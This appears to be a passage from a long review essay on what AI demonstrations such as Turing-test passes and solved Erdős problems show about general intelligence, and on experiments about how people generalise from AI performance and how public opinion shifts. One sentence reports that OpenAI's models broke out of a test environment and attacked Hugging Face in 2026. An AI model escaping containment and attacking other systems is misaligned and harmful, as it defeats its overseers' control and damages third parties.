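This argument barely depends on the Turing test. A system that can solve and discuss doctoral problems in several fields is a strong candidate for general intelligence even if it always announces that it is an AI. News reports that put the 73% figure next to the claim about AGI therefore make passing the test seem more important to the argument than it is.

The expert tier also avoids the objection that judges are gullible, because charm can sway a judge in a chat but cannot make an incorrect proof correct. Other objections remain, and the most serious is that expert performance may not indicate broad ability in a machine as it does in a person.

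Mitchell makes this case in her *Yale Review* essay. People who have one skill often have similar ones, but AI ability is "jagged", and a system can excel at some problems and fail surprisingly at others much like them. She describes how Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems. She also warns that those who write exams for people assume that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

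Mitchell's objection about memorisation applies to much of the expert tier, because olympiads and professional exams are tests designed for people. It doesn't apply to new research problems, because nobody had written down the answers. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dismissed the early AI solutions to Erdős problems as reworkings of known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems. The unit distance conjecture, which an AI disproved a few months later, was not obscure. That result is good evidence of deep mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence that a model will notice that the size of a kiwi doesn't matter, and the argument for AGI needs breadth as well as depth. The kiwi study tested older models, so settling this would require varying ordinary problems in the same way and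 giving them to the newest ones.

Chen and colleagues are right that evidence accumulates, but how fast depends on whether the results are independent. If a Turing-test pass favours general intelligence by 2 to 1 and an olympiad medal favours it by 5 to 1, together they favour it by 10 to 1 only if success on one does not make success on the other more likely, both among systems that are generally intelligent and among those that are not. Training on vast amounts of human text may help a model with both. In that case the pass adds little evidence to the medal, and the combined ratio may be little more than 5 to 1.

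### Does it matter how the machine works?

Some critics reject inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* comment to functionalism, the theory that what a system does determines whether it has a mind. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises the old counterexample of a look-up table that would converse perfectly without any intelligence, because it lists a good reply to every possible typed input.

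The look-up table shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. But it would have to be larger than the visible universe, so no real machine has passed a test that way. Maudlin accepts this and adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers using far less space. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in question.

Maudlin has a better argument about background knowledge. When a person gives a clever answer, we know it came from a human brain, and we can check that nobody is feeding them answers by phone. We lack that assurance about a machine built to produce such answers. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery store. A quick look is normally enough, but not once you learn that people have been making convincing fakes.

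An unintelligent machine trained on human writing is more likely to give a good answer than an unintelligent person is, so a good answer is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from the machine. It is still some evidence, and it becomes stronger as the problems get harder and less like anything in the training data. Maudlin's argument is a good reason to discount small talk heavily as evidence, but to discount original proofs much less.

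Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*. Language models work by predicting tokens, the chunks of text they read and write, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism fully explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are next-token predictors but treats this as misleading when offered as a complete account. That seems right. To predict the next line of a new and correct proof, a system needs some way of working out what follows. It might do this by reasoning, and saying that it "predicts tokens" doesn't settle whether it does. Leon Bergen admits in Johnson's article that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

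Quattrociocchi and colleagues give a more practical reason to care about mechanisms. They cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but where the evidence was mixed, people tended to hold back and models gave confident ratings. Someone who knew only how often they agreed would not have predicted this. If two systems reach the same answers in different ways, their agreement on familiar cases is a poor guide to whether they will agree on unfamiliar ones.

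People also disagree about what "general intelligence" means. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues first define AGI by the tasks people can do but later call it a bias to count tasks that need a body. The same machine might then be generally intelligent under one definition but not the other. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) likewise criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and objects to their question more than to their answer. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) suggests that AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. If so, it may be more useful to ask which tasks AI can do than whether it has reached the human level, and a Turing test does little to answer either question.

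### "It passed and little changed, so AGI will be uneventful too"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has often compared the arrival of AGI to the passing of the Turing test. In a 2024 interview on the podcast 20VC, reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*, he predicted that AGI would come within about five years and change society "surprisingly little", and he gave the Turing test as his example. He was speaking before Jones and Bergen reported GPT-4.5's result, so he must have meant a looser kind of pass.

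In the October 2025 interview transcript *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, from the investment firm a16z, Altman said that "the popular conception" of the Turing test had gone "whooshing by", though he granted that people quibble about what the test is. He said the world "freaked out for like a week, two weeks" and then carried on. He expected AGI to go whooshing by as well. When his interviewer Ben Horowitz remarked that it wouldn't be the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people and progress becomes impossible to predict, Altman agreed.

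Two months later, in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, the interview behind Kantrowitz (2025), Altman proposed that everyone agree AGI had already gone by. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him saying that it hadn't changed the world much, "or it will in the long term". The headline mentions the small impact but omits his remark about the long term.

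These remarks can be turned into an argument that AGI will be uneventful:

1. Machines passed the Turing test, and society changed little.
2. AGI will be like the pass in its consequences.
3. So society will change little when AGI arrives.

Altman does not believe the conclusion in this form. In the same a16z interview, he said he expected "some really strange or scary moments" and that the absence of a giant risk so far did not mean there would never be one. At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, according to The Verge, he predicted little change for a couple of years, "and then maybe a lot changes."

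Sam Altman's tone grew more dramatic in 2026. Early that year, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reported that he expected a faster takeoff than he had originally thought and found this stressful. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted him as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". In September he told Axios (2026) that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", although he thought things had gone better so far than people expected. By October he was asking the world to accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026).

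The argument fails mainly at the second premise. When a machine passes a Turing test in a psychology experiment, nobody can do anything new, because the experiment only measures a model that was usually available already. AGI in the sense of OpenAI's charter could "automate the great majority of intellectual labor". If companies used it that way, it would affect wages and research whether or not anyone noticed the day it arrived.

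A machine quietly passing the Turing test is therefore about as likely if AGI will transform society as if it won't, so the episode should hardly change anyone's expectations. Altman himself treats the two milestones differently when he talks about science. He told a16z that his personal equivalent of the Turing test was an AI that can do science, which he called "a real change to the world".

The first premise is also doubtful, because it confuses passing the test with the ability behind it. Excitement about the result soon faded, but by October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Altman's interviewers. Many of the effects of conversational AI came from this use and did not depend on when a model first fooled enough judges.

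Altman's other reason to expect gradual change is that people adapt quickly and institutions move slowly. This may be a good reason, but it doesn't depend on the Turing test, and it concerns the speed of the change more than its eventual size. The history of the test does support a modest prediction about announcements of AGI. Because AGI has no agreed definition, people may well argue for years about whether it has arrived, and then lose interest.

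### "It seems human, so it will behave like a decent human"

A pass might also lead people to trust a machine's character. They would reason that people who talk considerately usually behave decently, so a machine that talks that way will too.

The evidence that people reason this way is weak. Altman told a16z that users have a "high-trust relationship" with ChatGPT and feel that it is trying to do the right thing even when it gets things wrong. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and users could trust ChatGPT because it has been useful, whether or not it seems human. Mitchell notes that chatbots call themselves "I" and that people take them as companions, therapists and even romantic partners. This shows that people treat chatbots somewhat like persons, but not that they expect chatbots to behave well in unfamiliar situations. Jones and Bergen asked judges which witness was human,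 not which one they would trust.

A machine that seems human could make people more afraid of AI. Mitchell thinks that people who see AI as an agent with a mind of its own are more likely to worry that it will go "rogue" and seek power as humans do. To find out whether seeming human makes people more or less afraid, an experimenter could vary how human a chatbot sounds while keeping its answers equally accurate, then ask people how they expect it to act when nobody is watching.

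A model's considerate manner is poor evidence that it is decent, whether or not people often make that inference. In people, a considerate manner is some evidence of decency because both tend to come from the same upbringing and concern for others. A model's manner can come from a short persona prompt, and there is no reason to think the prompt Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 made it kinder or more honest.

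Companies train chatbots to be helpful and honest, and this training may well improve their behaviour. But evidence that it works has to come from how the models behave, not from their pleasant manner, which a badly behaved model could share. Passing is especially poor evidence of honesty, since a machine passes by persuading a stranger that it is human. Passing also does not show that the model lies of its own accord, because it was following instructions.

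### Forecasts that depend on a Turing test

Forecasters need a question with a definite answer, and a Turing test can seem to provide one. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass by 2029. Their rules are much stricter than those of the San Diego experiments. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

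No game in San Diego lasted more than fifteen minutes, so GPT-4.5's pass did not win the bet for Kurzweil. People who read a headline that "AI has passed the Turing test" might easily conclude that he had won.

Metaculus, a website that aggregates forecasts, has included Turing tests in two of its best-known questions about AGI. One is about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. To qualify, a system must pass the type of Turing test required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest that has since closed. The same system must also do well on a set of language puzzles and on the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and learn to explore every room in the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

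The other question has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. It must also score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

Reports of such forecasts often give the date when "AGI" is due but leave out these conditions. All four have to be met, so the forecast date is the date when the last one is met. If each had a 70% chance of being met by a certain year and the four were independent, the chance of all four would be only 24%. They are probably correlated, which raises the figure, but it can't exceed the chance of the least likely condition. The date may therefore depend on something readers would never associate with "AGI". For example, a forecast might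 move by years because of news about robot hands, and readers would assume that the change was due to progress in intelligence.

A two-hour Turing test with skilled judges is expensive, and researchers who don't think a pass means much have little reason to run one. A machine might therefore be able to pass years before anyone tests it, and the forecast date would then be late even if every forecaster had judged the technology correctly.

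## How people generalise from one AI performance to others

How people reason from one AI performance to another partly determines whether a Turing-test pass or a solved Erdős problem misleads them. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on this reasoning, usually by paying people online to predict what an AI will do. Some results suggest that people infer too much from a single answer, but others suggest that they often infer nothing.

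### Two senses of "representative"

In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles their idea of a typical case. They called this the representativeness heuristic. For instance, people who hear that a man is shy and tidy tend to guess that he is a librarian rather than a farmer, although there are many more farmers than librarians.

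"Representative" has a different meaning here than it does for demonstrations. A demonstration is representative to the extent that it matches its target claim, whatever people think of it. The heuristic is a way of judging, and it can make an unrepresentative demonstration persuasive. A fluent chatbot resembles an intelligent person, so someone who relies on the heuristic may conclude that it is intelligent without asking how often an unintelligent machine could chat as fluently.

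Tversky and Kahneman described a "law of small numbers", an ironic name for the belief that even a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. Someone who believes this will take two or three good performances as a reliable guide to how often an AI system usually succeeds.

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) tested how much people infer from short track records. The researchers showed 900 people the same 24 records, each listing the results of eight attempts, and asked whether they would count on the next attempt to succeed. They told some participants that the records came from an AI predicting share prices, others that they came from a person doing the same, and others that they came from dice rolled against a hidden threshold. People were more likely to count on a success after a mostly successful record than after a mostly unsuccessful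 one, by 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the person and 30 for the dice.

People therefore interpret an AI's record much as they interpret a person's. They may also have drawn the strongest conclusions from the least informative records. Share prices are hard to predict from day to day, so six correct guesses out of eight are weak evidence of skill. The dice threshold, however, stayed the same throughout each record, so six successes in eight rolls were good evidence that it was low. If every threshold from one to six was equally likely, the next roll had about a 70% chance of succeeding.

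### Human projection

That experiment involved repeated attempts at the same kind of task, but many claims about AI generalise from one task to a different one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) suggest that people do this through "human projection", which means assuming that the tasks people find easy, hard or similar are also easy, hard or similar for an AI.

Their account starts with an "ability model" of how people judge one another. The observer assumes that each person has a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics, and that each problem has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the problem is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the problem is easy. Designers of school tests use models with these properties to estimate pupils'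 ability.

Suppose that a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10% (these numbers are invented). A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak should expect the student to solve 87.5% of easy problems. A strong student is six times as likely as a weak one to solve a hard problem, so if the new student solves one, the teacher should be 86% confident that the student is strong and should now expect a 93% success rate on easy problems. Success on a hard problem seems to imply success on easier ones because it is evidence of an ability that would make success on the easier ones nearly certain.

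Solving an easy problem is little evidence that an AI is strong, because a strong AI would solve it 95% of the time and a weak one 80%, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. Failure is better evidence that the AI is weak. The ratio is 4 to 1 for an easy problem, which a weak AI fails 20% of the time and a strong one 5%, and 2.25 to 1 for a hard problem, where the failure rates are 90% and 40%.

Projection enters when an observer applies this reasoning to an AI and uses human difficulty to do it. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that the observer perceives as a weighted average:

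perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The weight λ ranges from 0, for an observer who knows exactly what is hard for the AI, to 1, for one who judges only by what is hard for people. Even at λ = 1, the inference is sound if the same problems are hard for people and the AI. Otherwise, the observer has no good reason to think that solving a problem that is hard for people favours high ability by 6 to 1.

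### The belief experiment

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their account with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schools. They measured a question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave the same questions to ChatGPT in August 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It did about as well on questions that people found hard as on those they found easy.

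The researchers then asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person had done on various questions, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT had done, and paid them for accuracy. On average, people expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. It actually got around 80% right at every difficulty level, so they overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones. People expected a human's score to fall about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%.

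In the second part, participants predicted whether ChatGPT would answer one question correctly, saw it succeed or fail on another, and revised their prediction. Success raised their expectations more when the question they saw was hard for people, and failure lowered them more when it was easy. Seeing one of the hardest questions rather than one of the easiest made a difference of about 13 percentage points after a success and 5 after a failure.

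The effect for failures is smaller than the effect for successes, but it is better evidence of projection. Participants always predicted ChatGPT's performance on a hard question, so seeing it solve another hard question may have impressed them only because the two questions were alike. If similarity were the reason, seeing ChatGPT fail a hard question should also have lowered their confidence more than seeing it fail an easy one. Instead, they lost more confidence after an easy failure, as the ability model predicts. But nobody in this part of the experiment predicted ChatGPT's performance on an easy question after seeing it solve a hard one, so the experiment did not directly test whether people who see an impressive demonstration infer that the AI can also do easier tasks.

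The predictions were inaccurate, but Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. For someone who knows little about how a model was trained, human difficulty may be a reasonable first guess at how difficult a task is for the AI. Learning an AI's success rate separately for each kind of task would avoid the mistake but take much longer. The guess works well only if an AI's abilities follow the human pattern, and several works, including *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), describe them as uneven.

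### Giving an AI too much of the work

Projection can lead to fewer successes when people use it to decide which tasks to give an AI. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people succeeded on 78% of one type of problem and 23% of a harder type, while an AI succeeded on 66% of both. Given ten problems of each type, the best plan is to assign the easier ones to people and the harder ones to the AI, for an average of 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 successes. The average is 13.2 if the AI does all twenty and 10.1 if people do.

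In their model, a manager who projects fully never settles on the best plan. After seeing the AI beat people on hard problems, the manager concludes that it has more ability than people and must beat them on easy problems too. The same reasoning can also prevent a useful AI from being used, because a manager who initially thinks it is weak gives it no tasks and so never sees evidence to the contrary.

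Participants in the experiment assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then chose a plan for ten more problems of each type. For 59 participants, the researchers called the AI Morgan, gave it a humanlike logo and made its sample answers appear as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, they described it as a "black box" and avoided any human reference. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group chose the best plan (55%, compared with 73%).

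This supports the idea that a humanlike presentation encourages projection, but the groups were small. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer also chose full adoption with the black box, but no more chose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample because they think many participants in the earlier one had misjudged which problems were hard for people.

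More than half of the Morgan group chose the best plan. A manager who projected fully would not have chosen it, so most of the group did not project fully, at least after 60 rounds of feedback. Those who gave everything to the AI could expect to lose 1.2 successes out of 14.4, or about 8%.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

Projection can also lead people to underrate an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with ParentData, a parenting website whose chatbot, Dewey, matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked. Dewey sometimes picks an answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on installing the seat and advice on baby food are both useless. But a person might misunderstand the question as being about installation, and would hardly think it was about baby food.

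The researchers showed 905 current and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. One group saw useless answers that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable misunderstandings. The other saw equally useless answers to equivalent questions, but parents had rated these answers as much less reasonable.

The unreasonable answers caused an 80% larger drop in how accurate people expected the chatbot to be, and a 75% larger drop in trust. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of all the parents who saw the unreasonable answers used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group, but these were only about 6 and 15 people.

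Dreyfuss and Raux regard Dewey's strange mistakes as poor evidence that it is bad overall, because most of its answers are very useful. Someone who sees a model miscount the letters in "strawberry" may reason as the parents in their study did. Even a child can count letters, so the same mistake by an adult would be strong evidence of low ability.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on how much this matters. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five mistakes. Some people saw it fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

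More mistakes lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one mistake to 24 after three and 21 after five. If people assume that AI finds the same tasks difficult as humans do, mistakes on simple diagrams should have lowered bids more than mistakes on complex ones. The average bid was 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

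This is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Before rounding, the difference was about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent. The true difference could be as much as three cents, which is the same size as the effect of two extra mistakes by the tool.

The average may also hide an effect. Participants saw ten attempts and a summary of the results, so they could learn which diagrams the tool got wrong. Those who saw it fail on simple diagrams might then bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and the two changes would partly cancel out in the average.

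Two other results from the experiment fit projection better. Mistakes on simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than mistakes on harder ones did. After five mistakes, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less if the diagrams were simple. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but it makes sense that people who know least about AI would rely most on what they know about humans.

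The amount of evidence people saw may partly explain why the experiments' results differ. Dreyfuss and Raux found projection in people who had seen one answer and in parents who had seen five, while Anthis and colleagues found little sign of it in bids made after ten attempts and a summary of the results. Some of the Morgan group seem to have kept projecting through 60 problems, so more evidence does not stop it in everyone. But projection probably affects people most when they have seen an AI do only a few things, as is common with public demonstrations.

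### Most answers change nothing

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied a much wider range of subjects. It defines the human generalisation function as the rule people use to revise their expectation of how an AI will do on one question after seeing its answer to another. The function is written b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen its answer to question x′.

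The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects from mathematics to law. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change their estimate. When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs led to no change. They then concentrated on pairs that a program had picked out as likely to change beliefs, so their full dataset overstates how readily people generalise.

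Where people did generalise, the pattern was often sensible. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when beliefs would change. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change expectations for a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change them for arithmetic. It also predicted that beliefs would change for 46% of random question pairs after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high, because the model learned mostly from pairs chosen to change beliefs.

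These results count against a broad claim that people overgeneralise. Most participants did not overgeneralise in the way that someone would if they concluded that a model could do arithmetic because it had answered a question about a sitcom. Leaving an estimate unchanged was often reasonable, since a single answer is usually weak evidence about an unrelated question.

Selective generalisation can still go wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. If a user correctly decides that the first model is good only for arithmetic and uses it only for that, every answer will be right. If the same user decides that the second can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable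 calculus and multivariable calculus questions, a third of the answers will be wrong, although this model can do everything the first can and more.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by comparing the answers of eight language models with estimates of what people would expect. GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a user who relies on a model when they are at least 50% confident that it is right. It came last, with 0.379, for a user who requires 99% confidence because mistakes have serious consequences, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence.

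The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The gap is small, and the beliefs are the program's predictions of people's judgements, not the judgements themselves. The 99% score also counts wrong answers 99 times as heavily as right ones, then adjusts for how many each model gave. It therefore measures almost entirely how confident people would be on the questions a model got wrong, and GPT-4's fewer mistakes hardly improve its score. The scores imply that this confidence was roughly 60% for every model, and only a percentage point or two higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. A careful user might be slightly less prepared for each of GPT-4's mistakes and still be better off with it, because it would make fewer.

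### One ability or several

The ability model assumes that people see a single ability within a field, but they may also see one that extends across fields. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, in sets of 12. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another player, who was either a person or an AI. The researchers matched the AI players' performance to that of the human players in each topic, so that real differences would not explain differences in the estimates.

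From the start, people expected much more of the AI than of another person. Participants who received no feedback estimated the AI's score at 3.0 points above their own on average, and another person's at only 0.8 points above. Feedback reduced this gap, but after 16 sets people still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

Participants also expected an AI's scores in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. After the first round with a weak AI, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in every topic, even in mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had been too low on average. Disappointment in some topics therefore seems to have lowered their estimates in the others.

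But participants did see the AI as stronger in some topics than in others. A statistical model with a separate AI ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single overall ability. After seeing an AI do well in one field, people may expect more of it in another without thinking it is equally good at both.

This is consistent with the finding that most single answers change nothing. Kelly and colleagues showed people scores on 12 questions at a time, which is much better evidence than one answer. Someone can believe that an AI's abilities tend to go together and still think one answer is too little to act on.

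People may also generalise from one AI to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. It also cites an experiment in which people who saw one AI cause harm came to distrust AI systems in general, and they generalised less when a person caused the harm. A failure by one company's chatbot might therefore reduce trust in systems that share little with it except the label "AI".

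### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

An AI also makes choices that have no correct answer, such as how much money to give away. In January 2025, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked 300 people to make nine such choices, and then to predict what an AI would choose on average for a human user. Participants earned money for predictions close to the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows four of the nine choices.

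| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants' predictions also leaned towards their own preferences. For each extra token out of 100 that someone gave away, their prediction for the AI rose by about a third of a token. More generous participants also expected the AI to be more generous in a sharing decision they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. He and colleagues found no evidence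 that people with more experience of AI predicted better.

People can expect an AI to behave like a human without expecting it to behave well. Participants underestimated how generous GPT-4o would be, but overestimated how often it would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4o's choices also don't show how a current model would behave, especially since the researchers made it answer without reasoning first.

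He and colleagues show mathematically that improving an AI can make users worse off if they underestimate how much it differs from people. Suppose that a busy user has a standard choice that is typically 10 tokens away from the ideal one, while the AI's choice is 21 tokens away. The user assumes that the AI differs from people only half as much as it really does, so they expect its choice to be 10.5 tokens off and keep the standard one. If a better AI is 19 tokens off, the user expects 9.5 and lets the AI decide, which leaves them 9 tokens further from the ideal than the standard choice would.

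Participants in this experiment had not watched the AI make any of these decisions, so the results describe what people expect before they see a demonstration. The experiment did not test how much seeing GPT-4o defect in a few games would have corrected those expectations.

### From prediction tasks to public demonstrations

The AI scores in these studies are dated. Dreyfuss and Raux tested GPT-3.5, the most capable model that Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4, and the trivia players were weaker still. The findings about people may still hold for newer models, though Vafa and colleagues expect that people's generalisations could change as they understand AI better. If newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks that are easy for people, projection will produce fewer false beliefs.

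Predicting answers for money also differs from watching a public demonstration. The experimenters chose the second question and rewarded accuracy, whereas a viewer at home chooses which further claim about AI to judge, or takes it from a headline, and usually loses nothing by being wrong. Asking people for a second estimate may prompt some of them to revise a view they would not otherwise have thought about. On the other hand, a famous proof or a lifelike robot could affect people far more than a multiple-choice answer. Population surveys can help show whether opinion changes after real events, but they seldom show which inference changed it.

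None of these experiments tested whether people take into account that a presenter chose what to show. That choice can matter more than the difficulty of the task.

If people do project human difficulty onto AI, the Turing test should be less persuasive than its fame suggests. Small talk is easy for people, so a machine that manages it should gain little credit for other abilities, while one that proves a famous conjecture should gain much more. But passing the test could also affect people's beliefs indirectly. If a humanlike name and logo encouraged projection in the Morgan group, a machine that talks like a person may do so too. People might then be quicker to assume that a system that proves theorems can also keep accounts, and quicker to dismiss one that miscounts letters. An experimenter could test this by having people chat with the same system in either a humanlike or a neutral style,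 showing them all the same proof or mistake, and asking what else they think it can do.

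## Whether demonstrations change public opinion about AI

Laboratory studies of inference measure what people conclude from one answer or a short record when a researcher asks them to. They don't show whether a famous demonstration changes public opinion. Researchers can study this by randomly assigning people to watch either a demonstration or something unrelated, then asking both groups the same questions about AI. They can also ask the public the same question before and after a well-known event, and compare people who heard about it with similar people who did not.

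The comparison matters because opinion also moves for other reasons. Suppose that concern about AI rises from 40% to 50% among people who heard about an event, and from 40% to 47% among people who did not. The estimated effect of the event is then:

(50 − 40) − (47 − 40) = 3 percentage points

A pollster who surveyed only the first group would have estimated the effect at 10. Even the lower estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if people who follow AI news differ from everyone else. Randomly assigning people to the two groups avoids this problem.

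Dreyfuss and Raux came close to a randomised test of whether demonstrations change public opinion about AI when they showed parents different exchanges with a real chatbot. But they measured trust in that chatbot, and someone can stop trusting a parenting website's chatbot without changing their opinion of AI in general.

### Surveys around AlphaGo and ChatGPT

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of three decades of New York Times coverage that found a marked rise in interest in AI after 2009 and more positive coverage than negative. So if a poll had found more interest in AI after the match than before, the match might not have been the cause, because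 interest had already been growing for years. A fairer test would compare South Korea, where the match took place, with a country that paid it little attention, using a question that pollsters had asked in both countries before the match.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is easier to study, because Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, was already asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2025, 50% of the 5,023 adults surveyed were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2025). TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports the figure for June 2026.

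| Date of survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and concern had hardly changed. Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months and has stayed within two points of that level since. It was no higher in June 2026 than in the summer of 2023, although by then AI had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad and disproved the unit distance conjecture. If impressive performances steadily made people more concerned, concern should have kept rising.

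The early result does not prove that ChatGPT had no effect, since many people had not tried it by mid-December. The question can also miss real changes, because it is not about what AI can do, and someone who becomes both more excited and more afraid may give the same answer as before. According to TechSpot, 71% of Americans in the 2026 survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Expectations about AI's effects can therefore change while the balance of concern and excitement stays the same.

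The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) covered more specific beliefs. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) compared 1,232 US adults questioned in November and December 2021 with 1,169 questioned in April and May 2023. People became significantly more likely to attribute mental faculties to AI, to feel moral concern for it and to feel threatened by it, and they expected sentient AI to arrive sooner. In 2023, one in five thought that some existing AI systems were sentient, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Some answers barely changed. Support for giving sentient AI legal rights, for example, was about 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2023, a difference far too small to detect with samples of this size.

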